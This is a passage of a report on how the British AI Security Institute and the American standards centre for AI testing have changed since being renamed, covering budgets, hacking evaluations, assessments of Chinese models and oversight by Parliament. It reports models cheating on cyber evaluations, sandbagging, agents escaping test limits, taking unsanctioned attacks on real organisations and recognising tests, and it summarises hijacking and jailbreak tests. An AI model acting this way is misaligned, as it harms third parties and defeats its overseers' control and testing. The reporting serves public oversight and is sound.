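Some of the differences follow from each body's place in government. NIST has worked on standards for decades, so a centre inside it was bound to have a role in standards. The British institute belongs to a ministry that can set up a joint team with the Home Office, whereas Lutnick's list of partner agencies includes Homeland Security but not the Justice Department, which prosecutes federal crimes.

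The difference over loss of control is harder to explain that way. Kyle had warned of it strongly in Munich, while Lutnick did not mention it. His closest reference was to "covert, malicious behavior", by which he meant behaviour that an adversary might have built in. On this subject, the British government kept more of the old safety agenda than the American government did.

The American name does not contain the word "security", although most of the institute's tasks concern it. The first function covers the security of AI systems, the second national security and the fourth security vulnerabilities, while the fifth lists mostly defence and intelligence partners. "Innovation" is in the name and in Lutnick's remarks but in none of the six functions. "Safety" appears in the statement only as part of the institute's old name. Judging by their tasks, both institutes look like security testers,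 with some trade policy added to the American one's work, although the names alone suggest that Britain had set up a security body and America an office to promote industry.

### Continuity or a change of priorities?

Commentators disagreed about how much Lutnick had changed the institute. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) welcomed the announcement. In a statement published by the group, its president, Brad Carson, called it a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carson credited support from both parties and from industry, and saw the focus on security and model testing as a sign that the administration considered innovation and security compatible. But he said Congress still had to give the centre enough resources and authority.

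ARI had a reason to stress continuity, since it wanted a Republican Congress to fund the centre. MacKenzie even traced NIST's evaluation of frontier AI back to Trump's first administration. That interpretation was generous, because the institute dated from late 2023.

Paulo Carvao, writing from the Harvard Kennedy School on 3 July, took the opposite view. The renaming marked "a deeper change in national priorities", Carvao (2025) wrote, even if it might look like housekeeping. Carvao argued that the United States was moving from AI governance built on long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to governance that put innovation, speed and global competitiveness first.

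Carson judged the centre by its tasks and Carvao by its declared purpose, so both could be right. The text supports Carson on model testing. Carvao's contrast also overstates how broad the old institute's work was, because Kelly had already kept it fairly narrow. Carvao has the better case on the third and sixth functions, which treat AI as a contest between countries. The centre now had interests to defend, whereas the institute had mainly measured risks. The lack of any promise to publish also supports the worry about accountability.

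Neither could tell from the statement how the centre would divide its time among its six functions, and it was so small that some would get very little. Axios had suggested that the amount the administration invested in NIST would be a better test than the name.

### A third name

The centre's next change of name began with President Trump's dislike of the term "artificial intelligence". At a summit in Washington in July 2025, he said he could not stand the term because he disliked anything artificial. "We should change the name. I actually mean that," he told the audience, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump floats AI name change at technology summit*.

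He acted on it 14 months later, on 29 September 2026, by signing an order hours after giving lunch to nearly two dozen technology leaders. Hindustan Times covered the order the next morning in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented it as an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". According to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, agencies must write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents, while existing laws, regulations and contracts keep the old wording. The president's science adviser is to propose a new definition for Congress to enact.

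Until then, "Super Intelligence" covers whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, which is roughly any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set, such as a program that recommends films. In the industry, the word usually means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities, as Giella (2026) explained in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The new name therefore does not mean that the centre has started studying machines cleverer than people.

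By 12 October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Officials added "Advancing" and put innovation ahead of standards, presumably to keep the abbreviation close to CAISI. Replacing only "AI" with "SI" would have produced "Center for SI Standards and Innovation".

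The centre's mandate hardly changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's web page, lists the same six functions in the same order as Lutnick's statement of June 2025, in almost the same words. "AI" has become "SI" throughout. The only other difference in the functions is that the centre now works with "NIST staff" on standards, where Lutnick had named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, and NIST may have made that edit before the renaming. The page still mentions "demonstrable risks", with the same three examples, as well as backdoors and burdensome foreign regulation. It also still refers to the Department of Defense, which Trump had since renamed the Department of War.

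A government can change an institution's name without changing its instructions. The 2026 case is an unusually clear example because the order applied to the whole executive branch and was unrelated to the centre's performance. In 2025, by contrast, Lutnick published a new list of functions along with the new name.

Still, a change of vocabulary has drawbacks for an office that writes standards. Wiley Rein's lawyers warned of complications if federal terms drift away from those in international standards, state laws and companies' compliance programmes. The centre is supposed to lead the world on standards for a technology that the rest of the world calls AI. Even federal agencies do not use the new term consistently. Giella found both "AI" and "SI" on the State Department's page about its AI supply chain programme, and "AI" in half of the 12 science projects that the Energy Department had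 announced as work on Super Intelligence.

The list stayed the same, but the centre's working arrangements were less stable. By November the administration had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to former officials in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), although the centre was still formally part of NIST.

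## What has the British institute worked on since?

Kyle claimed that the institute's work "won't change". Almost two years of published work since then show that the institute has continued to study its old subjects, with more staff and money. Its hacking tests have become much harder, and it has expanded its research on loss of control, the subject that fits the new name least. The criminal misuse team, the clearest addition in Kyle's announcement, has published little. The institute still lacks the legal powers that ministers had promised it.

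### Staff, money and subjects

By June 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) had £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, according to AISI's *About* page.

| | Before the renaming | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | About £50 million (2024) | £66 million (2026) |
| Technical staff | More than 30 (May 2024) | More than 100 (June 2026) |
| Grant scheme | Systemic AI safety, up to £200,000 per award (opened October 2024) | Alignment Project, 60 projects, £27 million including partners' money (February 2026) |
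| Director | Oliver Ilott | Adam Beaumont (interim), then Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell |

The budget grew by about a third, but this estimate is rough because the £50 million is a round, unofficial figure from Gregory Allen of CSIS. The renaming may not have caused the increase, since Hogarth was already planning a large expansion in early 2024. Still, a government that wanted to wind down the institute's earlier work would be unlikely to triple its technical staff.

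AISI gives only totals, so any evidence of a shift between subjects has to come from its publications. On 11 March 2025, less than a month after Kyle's speech, AISI outlined its approach to technical solutions for "misuse and loss of control". It published a full research agenda in May. The *About* page later listed seven example research areas: cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment, control, autonomy, human influence and societal resilience. Alignment, control and autonomy all concern systems that might act against their users' or developers' wishes. In the May 2024 results, only the tests of autonomous systems came close to that subject.

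The seven examples leave out weapons and crime, which ministers continued to list among the institute's subjects. Some of the research had little to do with security in any sense. In February 2026, for instance, AISI published a pilot study, conducted with the government's new Future of Work Unit, of how much AI models raise workers' productivity on common tasks.

The institute published about 70 blog posts between the renaming and the end of October 2026. At least 15 were mainly about loss of control, around ten about hacking and three about other crime. Two were labelled "Chem-Bio", and the rest covered software tools, partnerships, persuasion and the statistics of testing. These counts are a poor guide to how staff spend their time, and they probably understate the work on weapons and crime, where the institute has most reason to withhold its findings.

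The institute's leadership changed more than its research subjects did. Beaumont, who had replaced Ilott by December 2025, had been chief AI officer of GCHQ. That background fits the "security" in the institute's new name, though the link to GCHQ predates the renaming, since GCHQ's director sat on the advisory board in 2024. Hogarth stayed as chair, and Geoffrey Irving, who had joined before the renaming, stayed as chief scientist. Jade Leung, chief technology officer since 2024, stepped back for personal reasons at the end of September 2026 and became vice-chair, as the Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

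### Harder hacking tests

AISI tests hacking ability in two main ways. In a capture-the-flag challenge, testers hide a piece of text in a deliberately weak system, and the model has to break in and find it. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model must carry out a long attack step by step. The range is the more realistic test, because a model that can break into one system may still fail to complete an attack across a whole network. In early 2026, AISI ran seven models on two ranges it had built.

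In April it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. AISI found "continued improvement" on capture-the-flag challenges and "significant improvement" on multi-step attacks. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of the ranges, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second a few weeks later.

On 15 April, Liz Kendall, who had succeeded Kyle as Technology Secretary, and Dan Jarvis, the security minister, cited the Mythos result in an open letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats*. They wrote that AISI had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had assessed before (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They added that, on the institute's assessment, the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously.

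A quantity that doubles every eight months grows nearly threefold in a year, while one that doubles every four months grows eightfold. But "capabilities" was a loose word for what AISI had measured, which it later described as a trend in the length of the tasks that models can complete on their own in a "narrow cyber suite". A model that can handle tasks eight times as long isn't necessarily eight times as dangerous to a company with a competent security team.

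AISI has also published reasons to treat its scores with care. Testers normally cap the computing power an agent may use on a task. AISI found that raising the caps changed the models' measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve and even how fast frontier models appeared to improve. A low score from an earlier test may therefore partly reflect a low cap. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability. A model that reaches the answer by a route the testers did not intend can score higher than its hacking skill justifies.

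The same month, AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as the leading closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Both open models are Chinese, so this was the kind of testing Kyle had ordered in Munich. AISI also assessed a third Chinese model, Kimi K3, jointly with the American centre.

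The gap matters because a developer can monitor a closed model's users, block some of them or tighten its safeguards. Nobody can do this reliably once people run a model on their own machines. By AISI's figures, defenders have perhaps half a year after a hacking ability appears in a closed model before it is available without such controls. The comparison covers only hacking, and AISI counts from release dates, so it leaves out any stronger models that companies use internally.

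The institute was already studying hacking before it was renamed, and the models have changed far more than the research programme has. In May 2024 the best models struggled with challenges written for university students. Two years later, two models had completed one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish.

### Crime and weapons

The criminal misuse team has published less. It set out its plans in a post in July 2025, and in December it described how it works with government and outside experts to prevent AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Early in 2026 it published a framework for measuring how far text-based models can help with three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios. AISI presented this as a way to measure that help, not as a finding about how much criminals gain. The framework covers only text, although the fraud that Kyle described in Munich depended on live deepfakes.

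In July 2025 AISI also wrote up an international exercise that tested AI agents for risks including fraud. In February 2026 it announced a partnership with ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, to explore the security and social implications of voice AI.

The team may have done more than its thin public record shows. Its partner is the Home Office, much of what it learns will be useful to the police, and publishing a detailed account of where AI is most useful for fraud could also help fraudsters. But outsiders cannot yet tell whether the team has reduced any crime or changed any developer's product.

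Chemical and biological risks were a core subject from the start, and ministers continued to name them. Most of what AISI has published since the renaming is in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. The report draws on two years of evaluations from before and after the renaming, so AISI did not abandon its earlier programme in February.

On 26 October 2026 AISI published two studies of AI tools built for biology. One examined open-weight models that work with proteins. Developers can filter out training data that would teach such a model something dangerous. AISI found this filtering "effective and selective", but warned that fine-tuning might undo the protection. That is a serious limit for an open-weight model, because its developer cannot stop people from training it further.

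The other study tested whether coding agents could re-create published biological AI tools from limited information. Some developers let only approved researchers use such tools. If an agent can rebuild a tool from the paper that describes it, restricting access to the original gives less protection than it seems to.

### Loss of control grew

The best evidence that the institute has not retreated from its old safety agenda is the Alignment Project, which gives grants for research on making AI systems reliably behave as people intend. In February 2026 AISI announced the programme's first 60 projects and said new partners had brought total funding to £27 million. Not all of this is British public money, and AISI did not say the first 60 projects would use all of it. Even so, the programme is much bigger than the systemic safety grants the institute opened in October 2024, which gave 20 recipients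 up to £200,000 each, or £4 million at most.

In spring 2025 the institute's own researchers released RepliBench, a set of tests for the abilities a model would need to copy itself without permission. Later that year they studied how to detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. By April 2026 they were testing whether frontier models would sabotage AI safety research if developers used them for it. The institute also helps the government identify risks including "pathways towards any kind of superintelligence", according to a ministerial answer in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, from January 2026.

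Developers cooperated with this work both before and after releasing their models. In November 2025 AISI described its tests for misalignment in three of Anthropic's Claude models, including a pre-release version of Opus 4.5. The institute's published pre-release work in 2024 had mostly been about dangerous capabilities, but by late 2025 it was also using early access to study how a model might act against its users' wishes.

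AISI also continued its research on safeguards and on human oversight of AI systems. Its Trends Report found that safeguards were improving, but that the safeguards of every system AISI had tested could still fail, according to Computer Weekly.

In summer 2026 the institute had a loss-of-control incident of its own. During a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations", according to AISI's incident report. In October it published an investigation into why one of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5, had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack, in which an intruder tampers with software or services that the real target relies on. AISI also described changes it had made to the security of its evaluations and admitted that work remained.

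The incident shows why security and safety are hard to separate cleanly. AISI had asked the agents to hack, so the exercise was a security test, but the harm came from a loss of control, because the agents went beyond what their operators wanted. An institute that studied only human attackers would have had trouble explaining it. In September AISI simulated the problem in a follow-up and found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

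### Still no legal powers

The institute's research grew, but the institute still had almost no legal basis. In July 2025 an MP asked whether Kyle planned to give it statutory powers. Feryal Clark, a junior minister in his department, replied without saying yes or no that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems "at the point of use". In October a member of the House of Lords asked about binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd of Effra gave much the same answer for the government and listed the institute's research subjects.

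Regulation at the point of use means, for example, that a health regulator oversees AI in hospitals and a financial regulator oversees it in banks. This is a reasonable way to deal with a bad diagnosis or an unfair loan, but it doesn't help AISI test a model before launch. No hospital or bank is using the model yet, so no regulator at the point of use has a reason to demand a test. The two ministers answered a question about frontier models by citing a policy for ordinary ones.

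Voluntary access has worked better than one might expect given this legal weakness. AISI extended its research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and began a new collaboration with Microsoft in May 2026. A minister confirmed to the Lords in June 2026 that AISI had also tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their launch.

But the same exchange, in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, showed that AISI cannot delay or prevent a launch when it disagrees with a developer. A peer who wanted it to have that power said that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of both models, including some that could expose instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model "regardless". That does not show that Anthropic ignored the findings, since a company can fix some of the weaknesses and release a model with others remaining.

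A month earlier, an MP had asked how the government would move beyond voluntary commitments. According to Westminster Brief, the minister pointed to existing regulation at the point of use and to new powers over chatbots in the Crime and Policing Act 2026. Neither the existing regulation nor the new powers would give AISI access to an unreleased model.

Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026 and abolished DSIT. On 22 July the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced that the institute would move to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister. In September ministers were still deciding where other parts of DSIT would go, according to *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026). In October AISI's home page still described the institute as a directorate of DSIT.

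The move brought the institute closer to the Prime Minister, whereas in November 2024 Kyle had wanted to make it an arm's-length body with its own legal basis. Being close to the Prime Minister can get the institute's warnings heard quickly, but it offers less protection if a future Prime Minister dislikes them.

Burnham's ministers have been more open to legislation than Clark and Lloyd were, but have not committed to it. Early in September, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Onwurah noted in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) that OpenAI agents had escaped their test limits in July and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Later that month, Narayan (2026) replied to another committee chair that the government was keeping "the full range of potential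 interventions under consideration".

### Answering to Parliament

That other chair, Liam Byrne, a Labour MP who leads the Business and Trade Committee, had a complaint about the institute itself. His committee had asked to meet AISI in July, as part of an inquiry into AI and the future of work, and the request "went unconfirmed" for almost two months. AISI then proposed a date in the recess for party conferences, when the MPs would be away. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) told de Zoete on 7 September, "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament", and demanded a reply within eight days.

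The delay may have an innocent explanation, since the government was moving AISI between departments that summer and AISI was dealing with the incident in its own tests around the same time. The delay still matters because Parliament has few other ways to examine the institute. No statute sets out what the institute must report, it decides which results to publish, and much of its most important work concerns company or state secrets.

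AISI did appear at a public hearing on 13 October, alongside senior officials. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic and current representatives of four AI companies also gave evidence. The committee described the session in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), published under its new name, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. Byrne's complaint had led to the hearing within about five weeks, but the institute had no formal duty to attend another.

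In its November report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee criticised the government more than AISI, whose work it called "invaluable". But it argued that AISI was "not a regulator", and that voluntary cooperation could not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents or action when AISI and a company disagreed about safety. The committee listed ten gaps in British law and policy, including the lack of statutory powers to obtain models and the lack of any power to restrict or halt their deployment.

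Parliament could require companies to hand over models without giving AISI the power to ban the models. This separation is sensible because the institute would remain a scientific body, and somebody accountable to voters would decide what to do about its findings. Kyle seemed to have a similar law in mind in 2024.

### The letter of 29 November

Eleven days after the committee's report, the institute's directors wrote to Burnham about AI companies' use of AI to build their next models. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) said they remained "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also warned that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times'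 *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

The worry is about a feedback loop in which better AI can do more of the research that produces the next model, and that model can do more again. If people were no longer involved at all, this would become what the field calls recursive self-improvement. AISI's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November, explains that the resulting speed-up could leave too little time to measure what new models can do and to test protections against them. It also says that people still set research priorities and that progress might slow down.

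*#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post by ai-monitor, gives some of the figures behind the letter. Anthropic reported that AI models were leading 26% of its research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. In AISI's evaluations, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra recognised that it was being tested in 85% of runs, although the testers had tried to disguise the tests. Good behaviour in a test that a model recognises is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

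On 30 November, Burnham read parts of the letter to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of Commons committees. He proposed four principles: human control, openness from developers about risks and incidents, independent verification, and the use of AI for good. He suggested that the verifiers might work inside the AI companies, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). He said his intervention drew on the institute's advice and on conversations with the companies and other leaders.

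The most prominent public warning from the directors of the renamed AI Security Institute (AISI) was therefore about loss of control, and the Prime Minister had taken it up. AISI already does something close to independent verification when companies invite it in. To require verification of companies based in the United States, Burnham would need a law or an international agreement. He told the MPs that he would seek an agreement among the G20 countries when Britain chairs the group in 2027.

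## What has the American centre worked on since?

The American centre has done much of what Lutnick asked for in June 2025. It writes guidance on testing, makes voluntary agreements with developers and assesses Chinese models. It has published far more about Chinese models than about American ones. But after AI models became much better at hacking in spring 2026, the White House gave some of the testing to other agencies and restricted what the centre could publish. The centre also lost two directors between April and July, and Congress gives it no more money than in 2024.

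### Output before and after June 2025

| | Before | Since |
|---|---|---|
| American models | Published a joint test of OpenAI's o1 with Britain | Tests continue, but no full published report |
| Chinese models | No published assessment | At least six published assessments |
| Guidance | Drafts on managing misuse risk | Drafts on benchmark tests and on measuring "uplift"; practices for handling incidents |
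| Agreements | Anthropic, OpenAI, Scale AI | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenMined, the General Services Administration |

The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, according to ExecutiveGov, a trade publication. That total may include work from before the renaming. Developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none, which the British institute also requests. Yet the centre's news page, kept by NIST, has no full report on an American model since the o1 test of December 2024. The centre publishes scores for American models mostly for comparison with Chinese ones.

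Developers' own documents reveal little about the centre's work. In July 2026 Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* compared the safety documents that OpenAI had published for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic for Mythos and Fable. Both companies listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had found, but none from the American centre. The centre may still have found some, but outsiders can't tell, because companies decide what to publish and a government tester can ask them to keep a finding quiet.

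The centre's guidance moved from managing risks towards measuring them. The old institute's main draft, NIST AI 800-1, advised developers on how to stop people misusing powerful general-purpose models. SIIA (2024), a software trade association, was among those that commented on it. The institute then issued a second draft, but NIST's news page has no final version. The centre opened the next document in the series for comment until 31 March 2026 (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). It covers how to run automated tests so that the results are valid and others can reproduce them. Two more documents cover the statistics of test results and the monitoring of AI systems after deployment.

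All of this fits Lutnick's instruction to develop ways of measuring AI security, and the numbering continues from the Biden-era draft. The centre also returned to the subject of misuse. On 24 November 2026 it asked for comments on another draft, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is how much more someone can do with a model's help than without it, and it matters most when judging whether a chatbot makes a novice more dangerous.

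ExecutiveGov reported that in May 2026 the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their AI systems before and after release, and that it had renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. Later that month, according to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website describing the three new agreements and gave no explanation. Under a separate agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, the centre helps to evaluate AI systems that agencies are thinking of buying.

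### How the centre assessed GLM-5.2

The centre's most detailed recent assessment covers GLM-5.2, a model that the Beijing company Z.ai released with open weights on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the method and scores.

Testers downloaded the weights and ran the model on the centre's own rented servers, so they did not depend on Z.ai's service. To check that they had set it up properly, they first reproduced two of the scores that Z.ai had published. Then they ran the same tests on GLM-5.2 and several other models. These are five of the nine capability tests, with scores in per cent:

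| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (hacking) | 21 | – | 38 | 41 | 57 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking) | 39 | 32 (estimate) | 48 | 71 | 66 |
| PortBench (software, private) | 42 | 44 | 61 | 78 | 80 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software, public) | 75 | 74 | 87 | 81 | 90 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 91 | 90 | 91 | 96 | 93 |

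ExploitBench uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it. It has to work out from the patch what was wrong and write the most powerful attack it can. Testers award up to 16 flags for results ranging from crashing the program to running any code the attacker likes. CTF-Archive has 285 hard capture-the-flag challenges.

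The two software tests show why the centre builds tests of its own. GLM-5.2 was six points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real programming problems, but 36 points behind on PortBench, which the centre keeps private. Developers can train on a public test, deliberately or by accident, and a private test removes that advantage. The two tests also require different things, so training on the answers may not explain the whole gap. Z.ai had placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but the centre found it significantly weaker on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6.

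To combine the tests into one figure, the centre borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory. It gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the probability of success is

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If a model's ability equals the task's difficulty, it succeeds half the time. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, in this case from 35 models on 15 benchmarks. On the scale the centre publishes, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten, so a model with even odds on a task would rise to ten to one, or about 91%.

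By this measure GLM-5.2 was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In hacking it matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The British institute similarly estimated the gap in hacking at four to seven months.

The centre also tested whether GLM-5.2 was vulnerable to agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, calendar entry or document, and an AI assistant that reads them carries them out. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked. When an automated system kept generating new attacks, GLM-5.2 took longer to hijack than other open-weight models but less time than the American closed models.

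GLM-5.2's safeguards against misuse were uneven. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used known tricks for getting round refusals. But when they simply gave it ten ExploitBench tasks, it never refused to write an attack. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models did.

These results have several limits. The biology test measured whether the model answered and how fully, but not whether the answers were right. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its refusals, so the safeguard scores are only a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. For the capability tests, the centre used American models with their outer safeguards switched off, so those scores measure what the models can do rather than what the public can get from them. An attacker might therefore find GLM-5.2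 more useful than a stronger model that blocks the request.

Small changes in set-up also affect scores. The centre's July report gives GLM-5.2 about 21% on ExploitBench, but a joint assessment with the British institute two weeks later gave it 24%. Converting scores into months adds more uncertainty, because a single ability score doesn't show whether a model is weak at everything or brilliant at mathematics and poor at hacking. The centre partly addressed this by fitting a separate scale for hacking.

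### From propaganda to hacking

The first assessment of this kind, published in September 2025, was broader and much more political. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's hidden instructions as agents built on leading American models. With a common jailbreaking technique, that model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The centre also found that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by almost 1,000% since January 2025.

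It also tested for propaganda, which falls under the "malign foreign influence" in Lutnick's fourth function. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. In November CAISI ran an expanded version of this test on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when the questions were in Chinese and 7% when they were in English.

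Lutnick said the DeepSeek results showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The later assessments are some evidence that the centre does not arrange its tests to make Chinese models look bad, as a reader might suspect from its minister's remarks. In 2025 the centre had found that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. When CAISI (2026) assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro the following April, it found the Chinese model cheaper than its closest American rival on five of seven benchmarks, and said so among its key findings. The centre also chose its tests in advance, so it could not pick them by their results. It still put V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months.

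Neither the V4 Pro assessment nor the GLM-5.2 assessment has a section on censorship. By July the centre was concentrating on hacking and safeguards, and UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a later Moonshot model, covered only those two subjects. The 2025 mandate included assessing Chinese models, but the narrower choice of tests probably has more to do with 2026, when hacking became the ability that most worried governments.

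### What the AI Action Plan asked for

Seven weeks after Lutnick's statement, on 23 July 2025, the White House published America's AI Action Plan, a list of recommended policies for the whole government. The plan turned the centre's broad functions into more specific jobs, many of them shared with other agencies. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing for a hearing that January, sets out most of them. The public record of what followed is patchy:

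| Task | Visible result |
|---|---|
| Evaluate Chinese models for party talking points and censorship | Results in September and December 2025; none in the assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 |
| Lead the evaluation of national-security risks from frontier models | Tests of American models, mostly unpublished; a chemistry benchmark with Scale AI |
| Help build a national "ecosystem" for evaluations | Draft guidance on benchmarks and uplift |
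| Strengthen the government's response to AI incidents | A workshop in May 2026, a report on it in November, and joint guidance in October |
| Prioritise research on interpretability, control and robustness | Tests of hijacking and jailbreaking; little on the other two subjects |
| Help write technical standards for high-security data centres | Nothing on the centre's news page |
| Help collect intelligence on advanced foreign AI projects | Not public |

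The plan asked for work on interpretability, the study of how models work inside, and on AI control, which the committee explained as keeping AI systems under human control. Lutnick's June statement had mentioned neither. So by July 2025 the administration had put loss of control on the centre's list of subjects, at least as a research topic, although it had left the subject out when it renamed the institute.

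The work on incidents is the best-documented case of the centre and its parent agency carrying out a task. At the workshop on 14 May 2026, a NIST scientist and a member of the centre's staff quoted the plan's paragraph on incident response as their starting point (Raunak and Cihon, *AI Incident Management*, 2026). More than 400 people took part. On 2 November NIST published its findings, summarised in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (NIST, 2026), and listed an update of its standard guidelines on responding to cyber incidents as future work.

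The centre had already published ten voluntary practices in October with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. It covers incidents from preparation to reporting. A developer should, for example, monitor agents for unexpected activity, be able to shut that activity down, and check that the agents are properly contained before letting them resume.

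The three agencies defined a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and so breaks through limits set by its operator. Actions that an attacker told the agent to take do not count. This definition describes loss of control, and the country's main signals-intelligence agency signed the document containing it. The Action Plan explains why the centre was working on incidents at all, but the focus on agents that exceed their instructions is more likely a response to that summer's events, when OpenAI's agents escaped their test limits and hacked Hugging Face and the British institute's tests also went wrong.

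### Mythos and the June order

The larger changes of 2026 began with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose hacking ability had alarmed British ministers in April. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security. According to a letter to the White House from Budd (2026), a Republican senator, the order directed the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the NSA and CISA to create a classified process for measuring how well advanced models can hack. Those agencies would also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

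Under the order, companies could voluntarily give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its wider release. The centre had been arranging such access since 2024. The Wall Street Journal reported that some officials thought the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

Lutnick's mandate had left room for this by having the centre lead only unclassified tests. But he had also made the centre industry's primary point of contact on testing, and nothing in the 2025 text required the Treasury's involvement. The most likely cause is the models' new abilities, because officials who had seen testing as a technical service to industry now saw it as a matter for the intelligence agencies and the banks.

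The centre had little influence on the biggest decisions that month. Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic, and the company took down its Fable and Mythos models. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* listed Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, among the people shaping policy. The centre's director, Chris Fall, was holding technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick negotiated abroad. Transformer reported that the centre seemed to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, but that the results apparently had little effect.

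In August the administration finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. It had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News (2026). Transformer reported hearing in July that the centre would have a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards, but outsiders could not check this while the text was unpublished.

### What did the publication halt cover?

On 9 June, a week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. According to Gizmodo, one of the officials was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The officials were worried that people could use advanced models, including Mythos, for cyber-attacks or biological weapons. The centre would continue to test models internally and work with other agencies.

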